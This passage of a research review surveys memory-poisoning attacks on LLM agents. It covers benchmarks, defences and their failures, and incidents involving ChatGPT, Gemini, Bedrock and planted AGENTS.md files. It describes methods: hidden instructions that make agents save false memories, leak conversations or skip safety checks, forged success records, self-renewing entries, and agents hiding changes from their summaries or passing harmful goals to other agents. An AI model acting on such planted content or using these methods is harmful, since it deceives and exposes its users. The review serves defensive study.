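An attacker who controls only a web page or document depends on the agent to write the attacker's text into memory. Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which this happens, and nine weaknesses in models, prompts and software that let attackers exploit those channels.

The most direct way to get text into an agent's memory is to tell the agent to remember it, which the agent does without judging the content. Developers intend for users to give these instructions, but an instruction on a web page can have the same effect. The page can also tell the agent to follow the instruction only after the user sends a reply they are likely to give anyway.

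The second channel is the developer's standing policy on what the agent should save. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has instructions to save relevant or important information. A false statement about the user's workplace fits that description as well as a true one.

Agents also save summaries when a conversation nears the limit of the context window or a session ends. The prompts for this step usually don't tell the model to separate the user's statements from outside text. A claim repeated in a document looks important, so the model is more likely to include it in the summary. An attacker can also make the agent summarize sooner by using long documents to fill the context window.

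Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill. If a hostile document added a step to the task, that step becomes part of the skill. An agent that refines its skills treats every error-free run as confirmation that the steps are right, and later versions of the skill may depend on the harmful step.

Agents typically have no check between the decision to save something and the save itself, whichever channel they use.

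### What two agents stored and later used

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks delivered through outside content. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, another open-source agent, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attacks that put the intended content into memory, whether or not it has any later effect. A separate measure, the retrieval success rate (RSR), covers what happens in a later session:

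RSR = stored entries that influenced the agent's later behaviour / all stored entries

Across both agents, ASR averaged 50.46% and RSR averaged 41.05%. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

| Attack | OpenClaw: ASR | RSR | Both steps | Hermes: ASR | RSR | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
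| Instruction that waits for the user's reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim that enters a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a skill | Does not create skills | | | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
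| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

Hermes was about eight times as vulnerable as OpenClaw over the whole attack, though both used the same model. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the design of Hermes's memory. Hermes saves information more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads saved memories into its instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only if it runs a search. The features that make Hermes more vulnerable also help an agent remember a long project.

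The results come from a single model and may not hold for others. For email, chat and web tasks, the benchmark also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having it fetch the text with a tool.

### Why filters for instructions miss false facts

Dash and colleagues tested four defences designed to catch prompt injection. PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, performed best overall, detecting 67.7% of attacks and flagging 1% of harmless inputs. It detected 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 42.5% of those without them.

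A document might state, for example, that employees normally renew their network access at a certain address. The sentence contains no command, and it is harmful only because the address belongs to an attacker. A filter that checks only the document cannot detect this. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to save against what it has permission to store and act on.

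Dash and colleagues adapted three filters to memory attacks. PIGuard and CommandSans, both small detectors, improved, but PromptArmor did not. PIGuard caught 18.3% of the attacks without obvious signs before retraining and 46.7% after, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%. CommandSans improved from 28.3% to 43.3% on the same attacks, and its false alarm rate fell from 45% to 8.7%. The gains may be smaller outside the benchmark, because a language model wrote the test attacks from fixed templates and the detectors may have learned their style.

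### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six commercial and open models against an attacker who controls only a document, web page or other outside text. The attacker wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a standing wish to have files uploaded to a certain server. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

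The researchers looked for one reusable wording that would work with many documents and false memories. One language model proposed wordings, and another analysed why they failed. The researchers then tested the resulting wording on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's answers, including the user's supposed preferences and beliefs, and 200 concerned actions such as running programs. A memory counted as stored only if it kept the attacker's meaning.

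They measured the later effect separately by putting 400 false memories in a store with ordinary ones and starting new conversations. This gave every model the same number of tests, even those that had stored few of the memories themselves. The table's storage rates are for models that write to memory with a tool, and its rates of use are for later requests related to the memory.

| Model | Answers: stored | Answers: used once retrieved | Actions: stored | Actions: used once retrieved |
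|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

A high storage rate did not always mean a strong later effect. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory about its answers but used only about half of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored memories meant to change its actions, yet it acted on 60% of those it was given. When a separate program decided what to save, storage rates were usually lower, ranging from 5.5% to 86.4%.

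The false memories were much less dangerous when the user asked about something unrelated. The system retrieved them for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the full attack, which requires the false memory to be stored, retrieved and used, succeeded on related requests 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for answers and 3.0% to 66.0% of the time for actions. It never succeeded on more than 5% of unrelated requests.

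These overall rates are a better guide to the risk than the 60% to 89% reported in the conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory*. The abstract describes that figure as a share of successful injections, but the experiments measured it only among cases where the system had retrieved the memory.

Claude's low storage rates partly reflect explicit refusals. The software around a model also affects what it stores. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude stored few action memories even under more permissive setups.

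Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some of their successful attacks on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The attack therefore works on real products, but these rates are higher than its typical success rate because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked.

Instructions not to save memories from outside documents helped some models more than others. The best version cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false memories about answers from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. The rate stayed at zero on Claude and Gemini.

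*Bad Memory* (2026) found that models sometimes refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in their memory files, where a later session or a weaker model could follow it.

### Memory systems that rewrite what they store

Many memory systems don't keep text as it arrived. Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem use a language model to extract what seems worth keeping and reword it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, designed an attack for such systems. (A separate 2026 benchmark has the same name.)

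When the extraction step rewrites text, it can break AgentPoison by discarding the trigger as noise, saving it separately from the harmful content, or changing its wording. It can also split up the chain of reasoning that MINJA relies on. The MemPoison attack links the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement, so that the system is more likely to keep them together. Its trigger resembles a name, which a model usually leaves unchanged when it rewrites a sentence.

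Wang and colleagues planted one entry among 2,000 ordinary ones in each system. The table shows how often a personal assistant followed the planted content when a later request contained the trigger or, for MINJA, matched its target.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text unchanged | 72% | 45% | 99% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 26% | 89% |
| LangMem | 2% | 3% | 83% |
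| Mem0 | 2% | 3% | 95% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentPoison, since the attacker in the original paper could write directly to the store, skipping the extraction step. But it shows that results from a store that keeps entries unchanged are a poor guide to results from one that rewrites them. Rewriting is a weak defence against an attacker who plans for it. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased both the memories and the later requests, their attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

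If users share the agent's memory, as in Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack channels, an attacker can plant the entry through a conversation. Otherwise, the attacker can plant it through a document the agent reads. The trigger has to appear again later, either in the user's own words or in something the user asks the agent to read.

In a test on Hermes, the attack succeeded every time with three of seven models, but only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the planted entry in 20% of attempts. When other software wrote the memories and Opus only answered from the retrieved ones, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, Opus was much better at keeping false memories out than at disregarding them once they were stored. The high rates for the other models are less surprising given that the researchers entered the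 harmful recommendation in the chat as the user's own preference, which is the kind of information an assistant is supposed to remember.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, studied attackers who can only publish outside content. They found that improving one step of an attack can weaken another. Across four earlier attacks, changes meant to make the poison easier to retrieve cut the share that survived being written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. The writing step also removed some of the cues that help retrieval, and lowered retrieval success from 93.1% to 77.9%.

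The researchers' own method, PipePoison, tests each draft of the attack text on the attacker's copies of agent and memory software, then revises it to fix whichever step fails most often. They evaluated it on 12 combinations of agent and memory software, each with 1,000 ordinary memories that included the correct answers.

On average, the false content survived being written to memory in 76.1% of cases and changed the agent's behaviour in 73.4%. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%. Agents that had read no poison did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases. The retrieval rate, 94.2%, was higher than the rate of successful writing because it also counted entries that had lost the false claim. Zang and colleagues call this rate RSR, and Wang and colleagues use the same name for their own retrieval measure, so neither figure is comparable with the RSR in MPBench.

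PipePoison also worked in 58% to 74% of cases on combinations it had not been tuned for. Eight defences unknown to the attacker reduced its success rate from 67–73% to 41–66%. The most effective defence was software that detects and merges conflicting memories.

In these tests, the poison always arrived in a result from one of the agent's tools, as it does in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a later benchmark. The tool returned three items by default. When Zang and colleagues raised the number from one to ten, the success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%. A real attacker would also have to get the agent to open the poisoned page, and none of these success rates account for how likely that is.

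## How stored poison is retrieved, acted on and spread

A false entry in an agent's memory has no effect until the memory software loads it into the model's context. How often that happens depends on how the software chooses what to load.

### How an entry comes back

Many agents use similarity search, which ranks each stored entry m by how closely its embedding, E(m), points in the same direction as that of the user's request, E(q):

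similarity(m, q) = E(m) · E(q) / (|E(m)| |E(q)|)

The software then loads the k best matches, including a planted entry if fewer than k others match better. Suppose it loads ten entries and the user has mentioned taxes in six earlier entries. The software will probably load a planted note about taxes the next time the subject arises, even if the store holds thousands of entries about other things. It will rarely load that note when the user asks about flights.

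Other systems store memory as a graph, in which relations link entities such as people and companies. The software finds an entity related to the request and follows its links, so it can retrieve a planted relation attached to that entity. Lin and colleagues describe ShadowMerge, a 2026 attack that introduces a conflicting relation through ordinary conversation. When the software merges entities and standardises relations, it places the false relation beside the true one, and a later request is likely to retrieve both.

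Some agents load a whole list of notes every time without checking relevance, so a planted note comes back until someone deletes it or the software rewrites the list. Similarly, a sliding window keeps the most recent conversation text up to a fixed length, so planted text stays in it until newer text pushes it out.

### Why a model may trust its own notes

Software often places retrieved memories in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the developer's standing instructions. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that models are trained to trust this part more than emails or web pages. Defences that mark tool results as untrusted also miss the planted text, because it no longer arrives from a tool.

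An agent can also overstate a user's claim when it saves the claim to memory. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a user makes a claim in one session and researchers test the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agent rely less on the claim.

An agent has a different reason to trust records of its own work. If it finds a record of a completed check, it has a practical reason not to repeat the check, as Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*. Rechecking everything would lose much of the benefit of having a memory.

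These explanations are plausible, but high attack success rates alone don't prove them. A more direct test would compare how often the agent acts on a sentence stored in memory with how often it acts on the same sentence in a fresh web page.

### Trojan Hippo

In the Trojan Hippo attack, published in May 2026, one email plants an entry in an assistant's memory when the user asks the assistant to read their inbox. The entry takes effect only when the user raises a sensitive subject. For example, if the user asks for help with a tax return weeks later and mentions their income, the assistant emails that message to the attacker.

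Piet and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated email assistant across five topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity. Their attacker knew the assistant's instructions, tools and memory system, but not the model's weights. A search program improved the email on one training case for each topic and memory system, and the researchers tested the best version on four new cases. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after 100 harmless sessions.

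| Memory system | What the software loads | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit notes | The whole list | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | The ten most similar extracted facts | 80% | 85% |
| Conversation search | The eight most similar pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding window | The most recent conversation text | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | Nothing | 5% | 0% |

On Gemini, the attack worked about as well after 100 sessions as it did immediately. The order of those sessions mattered more than their number. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the sessions 20 times, the sliding-window attack always worked in 14 of the runs and much less often in the other six. Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of tests with conversation search and 35% with a sliding window, but in no more than 5% with the other two systems.

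They then tested four defences:

- Store only the user's own messages.
- Store nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has read outside content.
- Cut every entry to 80 characters.
- Label everything stored after contact with outside content, and block sending in any session that reads such content or loads a labelled entry.

The search program could adapt the email to each defence. The next table gives the attack success rate on Gemini, then a usefulness score, the average success rate over seven kinds of harmless task.

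| Defence | Explicit notes | Mem0 | Conversation search | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%; 74 | 80%; 94 | 85%; 99 | 100%; 86 |
| Store only user messages | Not applicable | 10%; 76 | 5%; 89 | 5%; 75 |
| Store nothing after outside content | 0%; 54 | 5%; 66 | 5%; 71 | 0%; 57 |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 85%; 59 | 20%; 79 | 30%; 89 | Not applicable |
| Block sending | 0%; 51 | 0%; 65 | 0%; 71 | 0%; 57 |

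The length limit did not protect explicit notes, because a short enough instruction still fits. Blocking is the only one of the four defenses that comes with a proof. The attack needs the planted entry to be loaded in the same session in which it sends the data, but blocking disables sending once that entry is loaded.

Blocking reduces an assistant's usefulness more than the average suggests. An assistant that can't send anything after reading the inbox can't reply to the emails it reads, which is much of what people want an email assistant for. Storing only user messages is less disruptive, but the assistant then keeps no record of its own advice. With conversation search, Gemini's success on tasks that depended on its earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%.

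### False successes and forged checks

Trojan Hippo plants an instruction, but a false record of past work can also steer an agent. MemoryGraft, a 2025 attack by Srivastava and He, plants records of tasks that supposedly went well. An agent that looks up past successes retrieves these records for similar tasks and copies the procedure they describe, without any special trigger.

FARMA, which Karamchandani and colleagues published in July 2026, forges the agent's reasoning instead. The attacker plants false records that a safety check has already taken place, so the agent skips the check. The attacker then adds more records that cite the earlier ones as precedent. This makes the agent more likely to retrieve the forgeries and defeats defences that look for outliers. One such defence, A-MemGuard, compares related memories and treats disagreement as suspicious. Karamchandani and colleagues report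 that it detects MemoryGraft, but FARMA defeats it because the forged records agree with one another.

They tested three simulated agents, usually with 50 trials per setting. A trial counted as a success only if the agent behaved carefully with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted after the poisoning. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | Step the attacker wants skipped | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
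|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Validating patient data | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | Looking up evidence | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | Comparing products | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The medical agent had to choose whether to import data directly, and nothing else in its input contradicted the forged records. The other two agents also had search passages or product listings in their input, which probably explains their lower rates. FARMA also assumes the attacker can write to the memory store and label the forgeries as the agent's own verified work, which takes far more access than sending an email.

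SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose, checks entries before the agent stores them. Four of its layers look for suspicious words and untrusted sources. The fifth, called the Reasoning Guard, adds up five signs of forgery, each scored from 0 to 1:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

The signs of a forged entry are a mismatch between its source and its content, a claim to more precedents than the store contains, many stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and a typical forged opening. SENTINEL rejects an entry if its score F exceeds 0.5, which requires at least three of these signs. On the medical agent, only the Reasoning Guard stopped FARMA. The attack succeeded every time without it and never succeeded when it was the only defense.

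SENTINEL wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine records, but its results against FARMA are much less impressive than they look, because Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of stock phrases by studying FARMA's templates. In a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the forgeries, the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection.

### Stored preferences that override instructions

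In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a stored preference to always use a certain tool. They took 36 tools from each of two popular software libraries and paired a safe version of each tool with a risky one. Each test began a new session, so the preference could carry over only through memory.

With planted entries in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They never chose it when their memory was empty or held harmless entries. Other planted entries made the agents perform steps in an unsafe order in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests.

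This is partly memory working as intended, because the agents had instructions to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines, and the preference for the safe tool was only a default. But removing that instruction made little difference, and the agents still chose the risky tool at least 94.4% of the time. Adding 100 harmless memories lowered the rate to between 91.7% and 100%.

The results on user corrections are more worrying, because a user who corrects an assistant in conversation may reasonably believe the problem is solved. After an agent chose the risky tool, the user told it to stop, but the planted entry stayed in memory. In every trial, the agent went back to the risky tool on later tasks.

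Summarising conversations before storing them reduced the share of planted preferences that reached memory to between 61% and 64%, but all the stored ones still worked. Xu and colleagues also tried storing the developer's rules separately from user preferences and telling the agent that the rules take priority. The protection this gave varied widely with the model and the software library. On one library, it cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% for GPT, 2.8% for Claude and 63.9% for Gemini. On the other, the rates were 5.6% for GPT, 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

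### Poison in ordinary emails and calendar invitations

Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested whether untrusted tool results could poison five published memory designs (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, July 2026). They gave each agent a simulated five-day working week of emails, meetings and changing deadlines. An attacker then sent a message containing false information, such as a new email address for a colleague. The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on four models.

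The agents stored the false content in about 98% of tests. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they later retrieved it in about 94%. The content changed their behaviour in about 60% of tests on average, but this figure appears to cover only cases where the agent had retrieved it. If so, the whole attack succeeded somewhat less often.

ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, was the least vulnerable, with rates of 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that agents treat examples as less authoritative than facts. But ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, so it is not safer in general.

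A prompt-injection check using GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of messages that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Torres and colleagues' own defence scores each entry for risk before storage and checks it again on retrieval. Its strictest version reduced the attack's average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B. They did not test the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked.

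### Entries that renew themselves

A sliding window should eventually drop planted text. If the window holds L tokens and each task adds c tokens, the text disappears after about L/c tasks. With a window of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens per task, that takes 20 tasks.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe planted text that stays in the context window by making the agent reopen the attacker's web page before it acts. Each visit adds a new copy at the recent end of the window, so a copy remains when the software drops older text. In their tests, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash read the page during three tasks and then worked on 20 unrelated ones. The planted text was still in the window throughout, while ordinary prompt injections disappeared once the window had filled. This renewal depends on the page staying online, so taking it down should break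 the cycle.

Similarity search poses a different problem for the attacker, because an entry about shopping won't match a request about flights. Yang and colleagues attached the attack to sentences on many subjects and had the agent perform 300 tasks that led it to the malicious page. This left about 240 copies of the attack in a database of 3,000 entries. When the software loaded 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 of them were malicious.

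This attack is hard to set up because the attacker would have to draw the same agent to the page hundreds of times. Torres and colleagues argue that removing duplicates would be enough to stop it. Rewriting memories also helped, as the attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but no more than about 15% when it stored reflections or refined lessons.

### Harmful skills and their descendants

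An agent that learns from its own memory can renew stored poison without an attacker's page. If it consults old skills while writing new ones, it can copy a mistake from an old skill into a new one that contains no reference to the original. Deleting the old skill then leaves the mistake in the new one.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, using skills that were accidentally faulty. Their agent worked through 50 command-line tasks in five rounds and added new skills after each round. Its success rate rose at first and then fell. The researchers removed the eight skills they had identified as harmful, then repeated the test with all their descendants removed too.

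| Skills available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Best round, 105 skills | 62.3% |
| Fifth round, 179 skills | 50.0% |
| Fifth round without the 8 harmful skills | 51.7% |
| Fifth round without those skills or their descendants | 56.7% |

In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program had led to two other skills, for merging and rearranging changes. Shang and colleagues deleted the first skill, but the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

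There were too few runs to measure the inherited harm precisely. The agent tried each task three times, so a gain of 1.7 percentage points is only two or three runs out of 150. Inheritance may not explain all the damage, since skills that are harmless alone can give conflicting advice when used together. But inherited harm is clearly hard to trace in practice, because existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent was consulting when it wrote a new one.

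An attacker could cause the same kind of harm on purpose. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies attackers who plant backdoors in an agent's skills when they can only supply tasks for it to learn from.

### Spread between agents

Agents that exchange messages can also pass poison to one another. *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, reports the best-known test, which simulated populations of up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. The agents all ran LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that accepts images. A single malicious image was enough to start the spread.

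If every agent talks to one other per round, the number of affected agents can at most double each time, so one affected agent could become more than a million after 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Real spread is slower because some attempts fail and affected agents increasingly meet others that are already affected. A population of identical agents is the easiest to attack, because whatever works on one is likely to work on the rest.

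In 2025, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented prompts that copy themselves from one AI email assistant to another without anyone having to click on anything. The assistant takes in the hostile text from a message and includes it in emails to its user's contacts, whose assistants do the same.

In a newer test from October 2026, Debeshee Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts and examined what those agents left for other agents. According to Lin and colleagues, the agents could write the goals into persistent memory for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the experiment tests how such goals spread but doesn't show how an outsider would plant them.

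## Memory attacks on products in use

Researchers have planted memories in ChatGPT, in Gemini and in an agent built on Amazon's platform. Businesses have tried to plant recommendations for themselves in people's assistants, and hackers have tampered with the files that coding agents take instructions from. There is much less evidence that any of this has harmed users.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a model safety issue, not a security issue. A month later, Rehberger reported a more serious version, which he described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red. In this version, the page planted an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send the attacker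 everything the user typed and every answer, including in new conversations. The app sent the text in the address of an invisible image on the attacker's server.

OpenAI had added a check against such leaks to the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023. But the check ran on the user's side, and the Mac and Android apps released in 2024 had the same weakness. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. After that, an attacker could no longer use this route to steal conversations but could still plant a false fact, because web pages and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

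The security company Radware later demonstrated *ZombieAgent* (separate from the Zombie Agents attack described earlier), which again combined a planted memory with data theft. When the user shared a file with ChatGPT, it saved the instructions hidden in the file and then leaked data before answering each new question. Outside text could still alter ChatGPT's memory in 2026, when Pulipaka and colleagues got the public ChatGPT website to save false memories.

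Gemini was harder to attack because it normally didn't use its memory tool while processing outside content. Rehberger got around this by making the save wait for the user's next message, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). He asked Gemini to summarise a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. Gemini ended its summary by offering to tell him more. When he accepted, it saved the false information that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It used the false age when he later asked how old he was.

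Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger's post mentions no fix, although Google said its product team might still make one. When Gemini saved a memory, it showed a notice with a link to the full list, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

Google had already seen the delayed technique in an earlier attack that leaked data. Techzine reports that Google responded by restricting the links Gemini could display, but took no further steps against the underlying problem. Like OpenAI, Google blocked the route by which data left the product. This protects against data theft but doesn't stop an assistant from giving bad advice because of a false memory.

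### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

Companies can build their own agents on a service called Amazon Bedrock Agents. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on a travel assistant that the team built there. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker persuaded a user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks, which also contained hidden text.
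2. The assistant read the page and answered normally, because the hidden text targeted the later step in which a model summarises the session for memory.
3. When the session ended, the model included the attacker's instruction in its summary.
4. Bedrock added the summary to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions, and the agent sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

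Each user had a separate memory, so one malicious link affected only one person. Developers can set Bedrock to keep the summaries stored in memory for up to 365 days.

Unit 42 reports no change to the platform and says the attack doesn't exploit a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent the attack by turning on Guardrails, an optional filter with a setting for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, so its demonstration didn't test Amazon's claim. The practical risk depends partly on how many customers also leave Guardrails off.

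### Buttons that tell an assistant what to remember

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that businesses were using these buttons to add a second request telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. The most aggressive prompts were meant to save whole passages of sales copy in the assistant's memory. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free software package, let a website add these buttons easily.

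This is good evidence that people outside research try to alter assistants' memories, but the figures cover only attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entries, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occurred when the company tested them.

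The number of such prompts in circulation is probably higher, since people also click these buttons on websites, and those links don't have to appear in an email. The buttons may also get past safeguards that treat web page content as untrusted, because the request arrives as if the user had typed it.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many coding agents read an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, from the folder in which they start. Planting such a file has an effect similar to memory poisoning, because the agent loads the planted text in every session it starts in that folder. The attack is not memory poisoning in the strict sense, since the agent doesn't have to write the file itself.

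NVIDIA demonstrated such an attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A compromised software library wrote an AGENTS.md file that told Codex to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk that a compromised library already poses. The objection is reasonable because such a library can do damage directly, but the planted file might remain after a developer removes the library.

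A supply-chain attack reaches developers through the software they download. In May 2026, the security company Socket reported one, called TrapDoor, that also tampered with the instruction files of coding agents. The tampering alone does not show that an agent followed the altered instructions.

A separate worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread in the same month. Hive Security (2026) reports that one wave compromised 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware used a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that runs a command whenever a session starts. This helps it stay on a computer, but doesn't depend on planted text influencing the model.

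*Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by Forever Security on 22 October 2026, describes a newer case. The company found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it told the agent to install a package known to be malicious. The agent tried to do so. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Forever says it stopped the agent before any of the code ran.

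Forever could not determine how the file had reached the computer. The full title of its report states that attackers are dropping such files from the web, but its tests showed only that a web page can do this. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in over 90% of Forever's own tests. About half of Forever's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code had started more than 1,300 sessions there. Each session might give an attacker an opportunity, but Forever reported finding a planted file on only one customer's machine.

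In November 2026, Google reported a case involving a suspected North Korean group. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route*, the group altered developers' settings to deliver a backdoor to cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. This backdoor was a program that gives an outsider access to a computer, not a behaviour planted in a model. Of the cases described here, this one and Mini Shai-Hulud come closest to confirmed harm, but both worked through settings rather than an agent's memory.

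### Forcepoint's imagined travel assistant

In the summer of 2026, the security company Forcepoint published Faizan's analysis *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which describes a hypothetical attack rather than a real incident. In the scenario, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

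The analysis involves no real product or victim, and Faizan calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". A short accompanying program simulates the attack without a language model. It finds the false claim by looking for fixed phrases, saves it, and repeats it when a question contains certain keywords, so it can't show whether a real assistant would save the claim or act on it. The program also includes a protected agent that rejects the false entry, but Faizan wrote both the planted text and the rules for catching it.

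TechRadar's headline, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, presents the analysis as a finding, but the article itself calls it a scenario and says there is little research on how well such attacks work in realistic conditions.

### Why the number of attacks is unknown

None of these reports identifies a user who lost money or data because an assistant acted on a poisoned memory. That is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because victims might not notice them. One reason is that weeks can pass between the planting of a memory and its effect, as David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). Someone who gets a poor recommendation in June has little reason to connect it with a button they clicked in April, or to think of it as an attack.

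By then, the records needed to trace the entry may be gone. Microsoft gives its customers search queries for finding suspicious links in their email, chat messages and click records, but these reach back 30 days at most, and a memory could last much longer. The queries look for particular words in links, so they can show that someone clicked a suspicious link but not what the assistant saved. People who use an assistant at home often have only its list of memories to check, and a false entry may look like something they once said.

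Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Radware, Forcepoint and Forever. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes its report partly an advertisement. These companies' reports can still be true, and security companies are among the few organisations able to see attacks on customers' computers. But they have more reason to publish an alarming case than to report that they found few attacks, and their customers are not a random sample of users. The companies that make the assistants have an incentive to play down the risk, and their replies to researchers have tended to do so.

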